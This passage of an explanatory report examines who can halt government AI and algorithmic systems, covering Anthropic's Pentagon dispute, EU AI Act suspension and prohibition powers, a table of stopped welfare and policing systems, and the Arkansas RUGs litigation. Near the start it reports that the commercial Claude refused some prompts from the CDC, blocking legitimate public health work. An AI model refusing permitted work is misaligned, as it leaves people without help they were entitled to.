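| Claude Gov on Pentagon systems | No prompts and no risk scores | Nothing already installed; it can withhold the next model |
| Microsoft's cloud for the Israeli unit | Its own records of storage and services | The customer's access to those services |

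The commercial version's controls can also block legitimate public work. In 2025 that version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic and its partners had to arrange suitable access.

Claude Gov's training gives it some protections that remain after the model is delivered. But Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare is only contractual. The company cannot enforce it technically or directly see what the department does with Claude. If officials broke the terms on a classified network, Anthropic would probably learn of it only from a leak or an insider. It could then sue or refuse to supply another model, but the installed one would keep working.

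Supplier terms have other weaknesses as a check on governments. The people under surveillance are not parties to the contract and generally cannot enforce it. A company can also give up its limits in negotiation, as Anthropic did with most of its restrictions during the talks. Congress could set a limit by law, which would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from.

Customers can also switch suppliers. Hegseth said the department had many other suppliers that had never raised Anthropic's concerns, and Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in a leaked memo as "safety theater".

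Refusing can also be expensive. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns about the designation. Anthropic could afford two lawsuits and kept growing while the March injunction protected it. A smaller supplier that depended on military contractors might have had to accept the department's wording before a judge heard the case.

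## The EU AI Act: who may order a public authority to stop

Anthropic could limit the Pentagon's use of Claude only by contract, but the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets legal limits on governments as well as companies. Each member state must appoint market surveillance authorities, regulators that can restrict an AI system or have it taken out of use. Most of the rules they would enforce against a welfare office or a police force do not apply until December 2027, and many systems that public bodies already use will have until August 2030 to comply.

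The act distinguishes the provider of a system, who develops it, from the deployer, who uses it. A city that buys a fraud model is a deployer, while one that builds and uses its own, as Amsterdam did, is both provider and deployer. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, most of which are listed in Annex III. The annex includes AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

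An agency might argue that a model which only picks claims for investigation does none of those things. The agency could not rely on the act's exemption for listed systems with little influence on decisions, which excludes any system that profiles people. Software that only follows rules written by people is not AI under the act, so the act would probably not have covered Robodebt at all.

### The banned practices

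Article 5 contains the only outright bans. The full text, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), prohibits, among other things:

- scoring people on their social behaviour or personal traits, if this leads to unjustified treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated context
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality
- building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or CCTV
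- live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for certain searches and serious threats.

A public body cannot disobey a ban, but it can dispute that the ban covers its system. A benefit fraud score comes close to what the first two bans cover. If it draws on behaviour unrelated to the claim, a critic could call it social scoring. If it predicts deliberate fraud from a profile alone, it resembles the forbidden kind of crime prediction. The agency would answer that its data are relevant and that it is looking for errors, most of which are not crimes. An agency that had justified its model by pointing to the scale of deliberate cheating, as Sweden's did, would find it harder to argue that it is looking for errors.

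### The stop button and the duty to suspend

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that human overseers can interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". This ensures that a halt is technically possible, but Perez points out that such provisions rarely specify who may stop the system or when.

The deployer of a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to *Article 26*, a page of the European Commission's online edition of the act. It must also suspend the system, and inform the provider and the regulator, if it has "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. This is a low standard of evidence, and the deployer does not need proof of harm, final legal advice or an order from anyone.

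A city that sees such a risk must stop using the system, but the city itself initially decides whether there is one. The act borrows its definition of risk from EU product law, which counts only potential harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. An agency could therefore concede that its model flags one group more often and still maintain that the difference is acceptable. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which the act does not cover, kept using its model after finding that the model's referrals of older claimants were less often justified. An EU agency with the same result would at least have to explain why it had not suspended the model.

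### Assessment and registration before launch

A public body must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, except for systems that help run critical infrastructure. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, the assessment describes how and how often the body will use the system, which groups it may affect, the specific risks to them, how humans will oversee the system, and what will happen if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The body sends the results to the market surveillance authority.

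Article 27 contains no approval step, so a city can file a weak assessment and launch the next day without waiting for a reply. The regulator could investigate because of the weakness, but by then the model would be scoring claims. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act*, a law journal article, argues that the assessment is a minimum standard and that national authorities may require stricter scrutiny before deployment. On that view, a country could introduce the prior approval that Green recommends.

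Registration comes closer to being a condition of use. Providers must enter most high-risk systems in an EU database, and public deployers must register their use of them with a summary of the impact assessment. If a public authority finds that a system it plans to use is not in the database, Article 26 forbids it to use the system. The authority has no discretion over this, but it does the checking itself. To enforce the rule, a regulator would have to notice the missing entry, which is much easier than measuring bias.

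### Who else can obtain the evidence

Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can demand the documents that the act requires. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the procedure in July 2026. Requests under Article 77 now go to the market surveillance authority, which must provide the documents without undue delay and obtain them from the provider or deployer if necessary. If the documents do not show whether a breach occurred, the requesting body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test.

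The city cannot lawfully withhold the documents, and an equality body no longer has to work out who holds them. But the body now depends on another regulator's speed and goodwill. It can still question the city directly where other laws allow, which may be quicker. Article 77 does not let it order a halt.

Claimants have weaker tools. A deployer must tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them, and they can ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the market surveillance authority. A complaint can lead to an investigation but does not oblige the authority to stop the system.

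The 2026 amendments also make it easier for an agency to find out whether its own model discriminates. A new Article 4a lets deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, if other data would not be enough and they delete the sensitive data afterwards. Lack of data was one reason the British department could not fully test its model. However, the article does not require anyone to test for bias.

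### The regulator's order

The market surveillance authority has the strongest power. If it has sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk, it must evaluate whether the system complies with the act. The European Commission's *Article 74* gives it full access to the provider's documentation and to the training and testing data. It can see the source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and other checks have failed or proved insufficient.

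If the system does not comply, the regulator requires the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. "Operator" covers deployers as well as providers, so the regulator can give this order to a city. If the operator does too little, Article 79 requires the regulator to take provisional measures to prohibit or restrict the system. Article 82 also lets the regulator demand changes to a high-risk system that complies with every rule but is still dangerous.

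The city must obey the order, though it can challenge it in a national court. It might have a technical argument if it built the model itself. Article 79 refers to keeping a system off the market, preventing someone from putting it into service, and recalling it. Those terms suit a product passing from a supplier to its customers better than a model that a city's own staff wrote and have been running for a year. The power to demand "all appropriate corrective actions" ought to cover that case, but a court may have to confirm it.

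When the same company built both a general-purpose AI model and the system based on it, the European Commission's AI Office usually supervises the company, while the national authority supervises the public body using the system. If the national authority suspects the company of a breach, it can ask the AI Office to act, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will.

### A discriminatory fraud model, step by step

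Suppose a city buys a newly designed machine learning model and launches it in March 2028 to choose benefit claims for fraud checks. The city has completed the impact assessment and registration. In September, its analysts compare the flagged claims with a random sample and find that the model wrongly flags applicants from one ethnic minority twice as often as other applicants.

At this point only the analysts and their managers know. Claimants have been told that the city uses a model, but not how often it is wrong about people like them. The table shows what should happen next.

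| Step | Who acts | Time allowed | Can the city refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the model; inform supplier and regulator | City | "Without undue delay" | No, but it first judges whether there is a risk |
| Report a serious incident | City, then supplier | City immediately; supplier within 15 days of either learning of it | No, but it may deny that it broke the law |
| Take initial measures and inform the equality body | Regulator | Measures within seven days of the report | No |
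| Obtain documents for the equality body | Regulator | "Without undue delay" | No |
| Evaluate the model | Regulator | No limit | No; it must cooperate |
| Hear objections to a planned order | Regulator | At least ten working days, unless urgent | It can argue its case |
| Correct, withdraw or recall the model | City or supplier | At most 15 working days | Only by winning in court |
| Prohibit or restrict the model | Regulator | Once the operator has failed to act adequately | Only by winning in court |

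The seven-day deadline applies only if the bias is a "serious incident", a term that includes breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The regulator must then take "appropriate measures" within seven days of the notification, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*. These measures need not include a full halt.

Without that shortcut, the hearing and the correction period would take about five weeks at their standard lengths. The evaluation before them could take much longer. After a prohibition, other member states and the Commission have three months to object, but the prohibition applies in the meantime. The process could still be far quicker than the 22 months it took a Dutch court to end SyRI.

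The fast version relies on the city to report itself. If managers decide that the disparity is acceptable and tell nobody, none of these periods starts. The regulator would need a complaint, a leak or its own inspection to find out, and a rejected claimant rarely has the statistics to show a pattern. The Dutch childcare benefit case went wrong at this stage, when the tax authority gave the regulator a false answer.

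### The dates now in force

The example has the city launch its model in 2028 because hardly any of the procedure would have protected claimants earlier. The 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III by 16 months.

| Rules or systems | Date of application or compliance |
|---|---|
| Original bans in Article 5 | 2 February 2025 |
| Regulators' general powers and the right to complain | 2 August 2026 |
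| High-risk rules for welfare, policing and migration, including the duty to suspend | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk systems for public authorities already in service by then | 2 August 2030 |
| AI in the EU's large border, visa and police databases, if in service before August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

The last date comes from the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

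An older system loses its extra time if its design changes significantly after December 2027. Many fraud models could lose it if routine retraining counts as such a change, since agencies retrain them often. Without such a change, a model launched on 1 December 2027 can run for 32 months before its operator has to comply. If a supplier lawfully sold one copy of a model before the deadline, the extra time also covers identical copies it sells to other cities afterwards.

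The original act already set the August 2030 date. The amendments did not move it, but they let public bodies add systems to the protected group for another 16 months. An agency therefore has a reason to launch a system before December 2027 and then leave its design unchanged.

### For and against the delay

The European Parliament and Council justified the postponement mainly by pointing to delays in the technical standards that providers were supposed to use to show that their systems were accurate, robust and properly documented. Many of the national authorities were also late. The lawmakers concluded that keeping the old date would have raised costs significantly and put the effective application of the rules at risk. They also said that they did not intend to lower the level of protection.

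This is a reasonable case for suppliers. If two regulators interpret "accurate" differently, a company may have to rebuild a product it thought complied. Public deployers also depend on suppliers, whose instructions they are supposed to follow when monitoring a system. A regulator that opened its first cases without trained staff might also lose in court and set an unhelpful precedent, much as the Austrian authority lost its ban on the job seeker model.

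But several of the postponed duties need no technical standard. A welfare agency can describe whom its model affects, tell claimants about the model and switch it off when the agency's own figures look discriminatory. The EU could have kept August 2026 for those duties and delayed only the requirements for suppliers. Public bodies had known about the act for two years. The delay also lengthens an already generous transition for existing systems, which are the most likely to be harming somebody now.

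### Police, migration and national security

Article 2 exempts AI that a public body uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the purpose, not the type of organisation, so a company working for an intelligence service is exempt as well. If police use the same tool in ordinary criminal investigations, that use falls under the act. A regulator may struggle to check whether a use is exempt, because the agency that claims the exemption holds the evidence.

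The EU AI Act covers police and migration authorities but requires them to disclose less. They register their high-risk systems in a section of the EU database that the public cannot see. When police report risks or incidents, they do not have to include sensitive operational data. The act's ordinary duty to inform people does not apply to police uses, for which a separate data protection directive sets the rules.

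Police face a stronger stop power than welfare offices in one respect. To search recorded images for a suspect's face, they must ask a judge or another authority with binding powers for permission, in advance or within 48 hours. If refused, they must stop that search at once and delete the related data. They don't need permission for the first identification of a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence. For live face recognition, police need permission beforehand, though in urgent cases they may start first and must request it within 24 hours. A refusal halts only that search or operation and leaves the system in place.

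### How independent the regulators are

To oversee AI in policing, migration, border control and justice, a member state must choose its data protection authority or another body that meets the same legal conditions of independence. Those conditions include freedom from outside instructions and protection against dismissal. They are not required of the authority that oversees welfare systems, so a government can give that job to an agency that answers to a minister. Article 70 does require every national authority to act impartially and, in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, to have adequate money and enough permanent expert staff.

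Clyde & Co's *Preparing for enforcement* (2025) reports that Luxembourg chose its data protection commission as the default authority, while Italy's government proposed the National Cybersecurity Agency, which works under the prime minister. That agency may know a great deal about software, but it would be in an awkward position if it had to stop a system the prime minister had championed.

In Sweden, a government inquiry proposed that IMY, the data protection authority, supervise AI in law enforcement and that Post- och telestyrelsen, the telecoms regulator, supervise AI for public benefits. A model that detects benefit fraud could fall under either authority. IMY warned of a large overlap, because agencies that pay benefits also look for fraud as part of the government's campaign against organised crime.

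Försäkringskassan, the agency whose fraud model IMY had questioned in 2025, agreed. In its response to the inquiry, *Betänkandet Anpassningar till AI-förordningen* (2026), it writes that the act's definition of a law enforcement authority may cover bodies like itself, and that the split could require very complex distinctions.

The classification would affect both which regulator is responsible and how much the public can see. If the model were classed as a benefits tool, it would appear in the public part of the database and the agency would have to tell parents about it. Classing it as a law enforcement tool would put it under the more strongly protected regulator but largely hide it from the public. The model could stay in use while the two regulators worked out which of them was responsible. A joint investigation, or a rule allowing either regulator to order a temporary suspension, would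 reduce that risk.

Försäkringskassan also asked for a broader secrecy rule for incident reports. The inquiry had based its proposed rule on harm to the provider, and the agency wanted it to cover harm to the future work of a deployer that reports an incident as well. The agency is right that public bodies will report incidents too, but a broad rule could prevent claimants from learning that an agency had reported an incident with its own model.

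### Fines on public bodies

Article 99 of the act, as reproduced in *Chapter XII*, lets each member state decide how far its public authorities can be fined. A government can therefore exempt itself from fines, as it can under the GDPR. Under *Article 100*, the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees AI at the EU's own institutions and may fine them.

An exemption from fines would not remove the power to prohibit a system. It would matter more for the earlier duties, because an agency would have less to fear if it skipped its impact assessment or failed to disclose a risk. Member states can also use warnings and other non-monetary penalties, which may suit public bodies better than fines.

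### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, no market surveillance authority appears to have ordered a public body under the act to stop using an AI system. This is unsurprising because the high-risk rules are on hold, which leaves regulators able to enforce mostly just the bans and some transparency duties. In August 2026 the European Commission gained powers to inspect AI models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Those powers are aimed at the companies that develop models, while national regulators oversee a welfare office that uses one.

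Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, but some were not ready. The European Commission may start infringement proceedings against those that missed the deadline, according to its *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*. A year after the deadline, Denmark still had no national supervisor and so no working route for complaints, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) reports that the Commission has also been criticised over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

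Until December 2027, someone who wants an outside regulator to halt a government fraud-detection model will usually have a better chance with the data protection authority. The AI Act does not change that authority's power to ban a use of personal data, and the power already covers systems that have until 2030 to comply with the new rules.

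## What the record of stopped systems shows

The table compares fifteen systems, fourteen of which were stopped. Each period starts at the first dated criticism from outside the body that ran the system, or at the nearest known event, so the periods are only roughly comparable.

| System | Who stopped it | Binding order? | Trigger | Time from first public warning | Did it return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
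| Polish job-seeker profiling | Constitutional Tribunal | Yes | Human rights commissioner's challenge | At most 4 years, to the ruling | No; government proposed abolition |
| SyRI | District court | Yes | Campaigners' lawsuit | 22 months from the summons | No, but a wider data-sharing law followed |
| Dutch childcare nationality indicator | The model's developers | No | Routine retraining | 14 months | No, but the model ran on without it |
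| Robodebt averaging | Minister | No court order | Lawsuits and legal advice | About 3 years | No |
| Australian job-seeker penalties | Department's head | No | Lawyers' warning | None public; 10 months from the internal warning | Partly, in October 2026 |
| Austrian job-seeker model | Data protection authority | Yes, later annulled | Regulator's own review | 5 months from the start of the review | No |
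| Swedish parental benefit model | The agency | No | Probably the regulator's questions | About 9 years | No |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | City executive member | No | Failed pilot | 20 months | No |
| British visa sorting tool | Home Office | No | Pending lawsuit | Not known | Home Office promised a redesign |
| British benefit advances model | Nobody | – | – | Still running after 41 months | – |
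| ICE's Hurricane Score | ICE | No | Possibly the federal deadline | Not known | Not known |
| Chicago's ShotSpotter | Mayor | No | Expiring contract | About 3 years | City is seeking a replacement |
| Evanston's Flock cameras | City | No | State audit | Under a month | Supplier put cameras back; city covered them |
| Claude in US agencies | President | Yes, until a judge barred it | Contract dispute | 1 day from Anthropic's public refusal | Agencies may use it; Pentagon exclusion stands |
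| Microsoft's cloud for an Israeli unit | Supplier | No | Press reports | 7 weeks | Unit reportedly planned to use another cloud |

In nine of the fourteen cases, the government body that ran the system stopped it. Courts and regulators ordered only three of the halts. But the Australian minister, the Swedish agency and the Home Office each already faced an open court or regulatory case when they stopped their systems. By stopping first, they avoided a ruling that might have limited what they did next.

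Systems that checked or recovered benefits tended to last for years once they were running. The Austrian model, which had not yet launched nationally, was stopped five months after the regulator opened its review. Claude and Evanston's cameras were in daily use but were still stopped quickly, because the people who ended their use did not first have to prove anything to a judge. The president's order came so quickly partly because he skipped the hearing that a court later held Anthropic should have had.

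A system's return depended more on the agency's continuing need for it than on the legal form of the halt. Austria's employment service did not revive its model even though the regulator lost in court. The SyRI judgment stood, but the Dutch parliament passed a broader law for combining files. Sweden's agency could use employers' records instead of its risk profile. Australia's department had no substitute for the penalties that parliament had written into law, and it began to restore them.

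### Sixty-one cancelled systems

Most of these cases are well known because they became scandals or lawsuits. Redden, Brand and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab, a research group, searched more widely for *Automating Public Services* (2022). They asked researchers and campaigners for examples of automated decision systems that governments had paused or cancelled, and ran keyword searches of news reports, official documents and websites. They searched in Australia, New Zealand, Canada, the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe, and found 61 systems, 33 of them in North America. They did the research between February and September 2020, before most of the halts in the table.

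In 31 of the 61 cases, governments dropped the system after putting it into use. They dropped nine more after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums, many on facial recognition, that the researchers classed as pre-emptive. The researchers caution that some police forces may already have been trying the technology through outside suppliers.

The team studied twelve cases more closely, four each in fraud detection, child welfare and policing. They collected court papers, audits and press reports, and interviewed 23 people. In one case, the German state of Baden-Württemberg tried a crime prediction system called PRECOBS for four years, commissioned an independent evaluation and then decided against using the system.

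The study records the causes of each cancellation, and a system could have several:

| Cause | Systems |
|---|---|
| Doubts within government about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Concern within government about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical official review | 12 |

Including less common causes, such as procurement problems, the total is 147, or 2.4 per system. Nine of the 19 cases counted as "legal action" were city councils passing bans. The other ten were challenges to a system's legality. Eight of these succeeded, one was undecided, and one ended early because the government dropped the system.

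Outside pressure was common when governments cancelled systems already in use. Of the 31 such systems, 17 had attracted critical media coverage, and an official review or legal challenge helped end 18.

These figures cannot show how well any kind of pressure works, because Redden and colleagues looked only at systems that were stopped. The study would report the same 24 successes for journalists whether they had also investigated five systems that kept running or 200, though publicity would look very effective in the first case and mostly ineffective in the second. Britain's advances model has faced pressure from journalists, campaigners and a committee of MPs, but it would not appear in the study because it has not been stopped.

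### Campaigns that failed as well as those that succeeded

A later study, *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024), examined both successful and failed campaigns against 40 algorithms run by governments and companies. The owners had abandoned 24 of the algorithms, at least in one place, and were still using the rest. The researchers built a timeline for each from public sources and found six phases that many campaigns share. People discover the system or its harm, gather evidence, spread the word and argue with the owner. Then someone decides what to do, and an abandoned system winds down. Phases can repeat, and some campaigns skip phases.

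Owners chose to end most of the abandoned systems, which matches the table. When courts or government agencies forced a halt, it took far longer, often several years. Consumer products such as chatbots were stopped faster than government systems used on people who might not know about them. Owners also found it harder to drop an algorithm when other parts of the organisation depended on it.

Publicity sometimes stopped a system quickly. Two weeks after an Associated Press investigation, Oregon halted a trial of software that predicted child maltreatment. The trial had been running for four years. In Jordan, by contrast, officials refused to release the poverty indicators behind an algorithm that allocates cash aid, and the algorithm was still in use when the study appeared.

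Johnson and colleagues also conclude that passing a new ban takes far less time than fighting a case under existing law. That comparison may understate how long legislation takes, since Redden's team found that years of campaigning had preceded the city bans in their study. The figure of 24 out of 40 is not a success rate, because the researchers chose cases for their variety and the amount of public documentation, so unreported campaigns had little chance of inclusion.

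### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez started from harm rather than campaigns or cancellations, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately code 1,400 incidents using instructions he had fixed beforehand. He settled their disagreements by rules and decided some hard cases himself. After he excluded incidents in which AI was only incidental, 1,213 remained.

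In 972 of them, about 80 per cent, nobody stopped the system. The other 241 stops break down as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private organisation's own decision | 76 |
| An administrative or executive order | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

He then asked what could have stopped the 972 incidents. In 340, someone had the means to stop the system but did not use them. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 and technology was missing in 126.

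The 80 per cent figure needs some care because a withdrawal after the harm is complete does not count as a stop, and because a database of things that went wrong will miss many harms that somebody quietly prevented. The missing-authority figure is even less reliable. The two models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 per cent of incidents, compared with about 80 per cent for whether and how a stop had occurred. Perez also coded the spread of deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, which adds to the 506. Few of these incidents resemble a welfare office using AI to score claims.

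His distinction between missing authority and unused authority is also less clear for public systems. One of his examples of missing authority is COMPAS, software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. But Wisconsin's supreme court heard a challenge to its use in sentencing and allowed that use, with cautions, which looks more like authority the judges chose not to use. Australian ministers could also have ended Robodebt at any time, while the tribunal and the Ombudsman could not. So with government systems, mostly outsiders lack the authority to stop them.

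Perez also surveyed forty laws, treaties, technical standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system or service, or to make stopping possible: the EU AI Act, a California law, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. Three of the seven deal with a system in operation. Vietnam's law is the most complete. It requires developers and providers to take technical measures to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and it lets state agencies require a suspension.

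He reads the EU act as giving public authorities power only over whether a system is available on the market, although he notes that its definition of "recall" includes disabling a system already in use.

The survey understates the law available against governments because it leaves out general legislation. It does not count the GDPR, which Austria's regulator applied, or the human rights convention used to end SyRI. It also omits the White House budget office's rule for federal agencies. None of the binding orders in the table relied on any of the seven instruments, although the Swedish agency cited the EU act when it explained its withdrawal.

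### Four explanations, and the cases that fit them worst

An outside body with binding power is the most obvious explanation for an effective stop. It explains the Polish, SyRI and Austrian cases, and probably some withdrawals made while a case was pending. It fits the Dutch childcare benefit model worst. The data protection authority had the power to ban the use of nationality, but after the tax authority's false denial, the regulator had no proof until the developers had already dropped the indicator, so it could not use that power in time.

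Who has to prove the case may matter as much as whether outsiders have access to a system's inner workings. Amsterdam's detailed tests suggest that access matters, since they gave a politician clear reasons to stop. But the challenge to SyRI succeeded without it, largely because the state, which had the burden of proof, kept its risk model from the judges. Campaigners preparing a challenge to a British benefits algorithm had to establish its effects themselves, and gave up.

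Access to code also seems less important than access to results. The Swedish journalists never saw how the model worked, but they were able to show the disparities using figures on whom it had selected. Anyone could have understood Robodebt's arithmetic, yet the scheme continued for years.

The third explanation is that an outside party can sue or publish. Lawsuits hastened the end of Robodebt and the British visa tool, and reporting led to the Swedish inspection. Britain's advances model fits this explanation worst, since publicity about its bias has brought neither a lawsuit nor an order to switch it off. Publicity has worked better when it reached someone with the power and a reason to act, such as a regulator looking for a case or an elected official who would have to defend the system.

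Officials can more easily agree to halt an AI system when they have a working fallback. Amsterdam's caseworkers were still selecting applications, so the city lost little when it ended Smart Check. Chicago fits this explanation worst. Its mayor shut down ShotSpotter without a replacement, and the city still has none two years later. A fallback seems to matter more for whether a halt lasts. Chicago's council has pressed for a new system ever since, and in Arkansas the lack of an agreed alternative helped bring an algorithm back within months of a court's ban.

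### Arkansas: a judge blocks a quick return

Arkansas pays for home care for disabled people through ARChoices, part of the public health insurance scheme Medicaid. The care includes help with bathing, cooking and getting out of bed. Until 2016, nurses used their own judgement to decide how many hours each person needed. The state's human services department then switched to Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs, a rule-based formula with no machine learning.

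In November 2016 a federal judge found that the department had not properly notified people of the change, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016). A group of recipients, including Bradley Ledgerwood, sued separately in state court, saying the formula had cut their care by an average of 43 per cent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. At first, state judge Wendell Griffen protected only the people who had sued.

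On 14 May 2018 Griffen went further and barred the department from using RUGs for anyone until it had "properly promulgated" the rule, because it had not given the public adequate notice or a proper chance to comment. According to the Supreme Court of Arkansas in *Ark. Dep't of Human Servs. v. Ledgerwood* (2019), within three days the department took an emergency rule containing the same formula to a committee of legislators, who approved it, and on 18 May it filed a "notice of compliance" with Griffen's court.

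An emergency rule can skip public notice and comment, but it lasts no more than 120 days. The department must also explain in writing why there is an imminent danger to the public or why federal law requires the rule. At a hearing on 23 May, the official who had signed that explanation testified that she knew of no facts establishing such a danger. Griffen called the emergency "manufactured", blocked the rule and held the department in contempt of court.

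His order kept the formula out of use for another four and a half months. The department then followed the ordinary procedure, with public comments and five hearings, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. Griffen lifted his ban on 8 October 2018, and the department resumed using RUGs until it switched to a different method in January 2019.

That April the state's supreme court overturned the contempt finding by five votes to two. The majority held that Griffen's injunction had required only proper promulgation, and that the emergency procedure met that requirement. The dissenting chief justice thought the department had deliberately revived the method it had been ordered not to use. By then the dispute over the emergency rule was moot, so the court dismissed that part of the appeal without deciding whether Griffen had been right to block the rule.

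The trial judge, Griffen, therefore prevented a quick return, but his original order was too loosely worded to forbid one. The US government had exploited a similar gap when it replaced its blocked moratorium on deepwater drilling. If Griffen's order had explicitly required public notice and comment, the emergency rule would clearly have violated it.

Winning on procedure also left the state free to cut people's care by another method. Under the 2019 system, the department ended one person's care and cut that of two others by about 30 per cent without waiting for their appeals. Legal Aid had already complained at least 18 times since 2016 that the department was cutting benefits during appeals. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements* (2023) reports that the case ended with a $460,000 settlement and better appeal procedures for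 roughly 11,000 people. Johnson's team links that payment to the RUGs formula, but Legal Aid, which brought the case, links it to the 2019 system that replaced the formula.

### What stopping costs

Arkansas offers the clearest evidence that a halt can hurt the people it is meant to protect. When Griffen lifted the ban, almost 2,400 applications for care were waiting and more than 2,800 existing recipients were overdue for their annual assessment. People already in the programme presumably kept their old hours, but new applicants received none.

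The department said the ban left it with no way to assess anyone. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who brought the case, replied that nurses could go back to deciding, as they had before 2016. A federal Medicaid official later told the state that this was not allowed, according to another report in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. But Griffen had found no evidence that the department asked federal officials about alternatives before it declared an emergency. Better preparation might have avoided much of the backlog.

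Leaving a faulty system on can also delay payments. During the pandemic, a different Arkansas agency used an algorithm that wrongly flagged thousands of unemployment claims, and some people waited more than a year for their money, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas (2022). The group had to go to the state's supreme court to get information about how the algorithm worked.

Agencies most often mention missed fraud as the cost of stopping a system, and its size depends on how much fraud the system was catching. Michigan used a matching system called MiDAS to accuse more than 40,000 people of unemployment fraud in two years, and demanded repayment with penalties of 400 per cent. An audit found that 93 per cent of the accusations were wrong (Gilman 2026, *Code and Consequences*). If that rate held for all the accusations, about 2,800 were right, so the state gave up very little by stopping the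 system. Britain's advances model has saved less than £5 million in three years.

But organised criminals can commit fraud on a huge scale. Gilman cites an official estimate that thieves took between $100 billion and $135 billion in US unemployment benefits during the pandemic, or 11 to 15 per cent of all the money paid out. Many used stolen identities. Switching off a tool that reliably detected this kind of fraud would be expensive, even if the tool also delayed some honest claims. An agency that wants to keep a fraud model on these grounds should be able to show which kind of fraud the model finds.

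When a system is stopped, its work usually returns to staff. Michigan went back to having people assess suspected fraud, and in 2017 its legislature made this compulsory. Australia needed staff to hold back the penalties it had paused, and most of its repair budget will pay human decision-makers. The law required human decisions all along, so it would be unfair to count all of that spending as a cost of the pause. Human decisions can also bring back old problems, as Amsterdam found when it measured its caseworkers' bias.

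Some costs come from contracts and lawyers. Indiana automated its welfare system under a contract with IBM, and thousands of people lost food stamps, Medicaid or other benefits. When the system failed to work as promised, IBM still expected the state to honour the contract, which led to a long and expensive lawsuit. In Idaho, lawyers for disabled people spent more than 2,000 hours and over $40,000 on experts to challenge a formula for home-care budgets.

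Idaho's settlement was unusual in restoring the original budgets of people whose care the formula had cut. Johnson's team found that most owners who abandoned a working algorithm did not revisit its past decisions. Britain's exam boards also did so, withdrawing all the grades an algorithm had set and reissuing them using teachers' assessments. Reopening old decisions makes a halt much more expensive, but the people who prompted the halt may gain nothing if those decisions stand.

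The same study advises an algorithm's owners to plan and budget for working without it before they depend on it. Arkansas had no such plan. An agency that relies on federal money would also need to get its fallback approved in advance, so that a judge who orders a halt knows whether nurses may go back to making the decisions.
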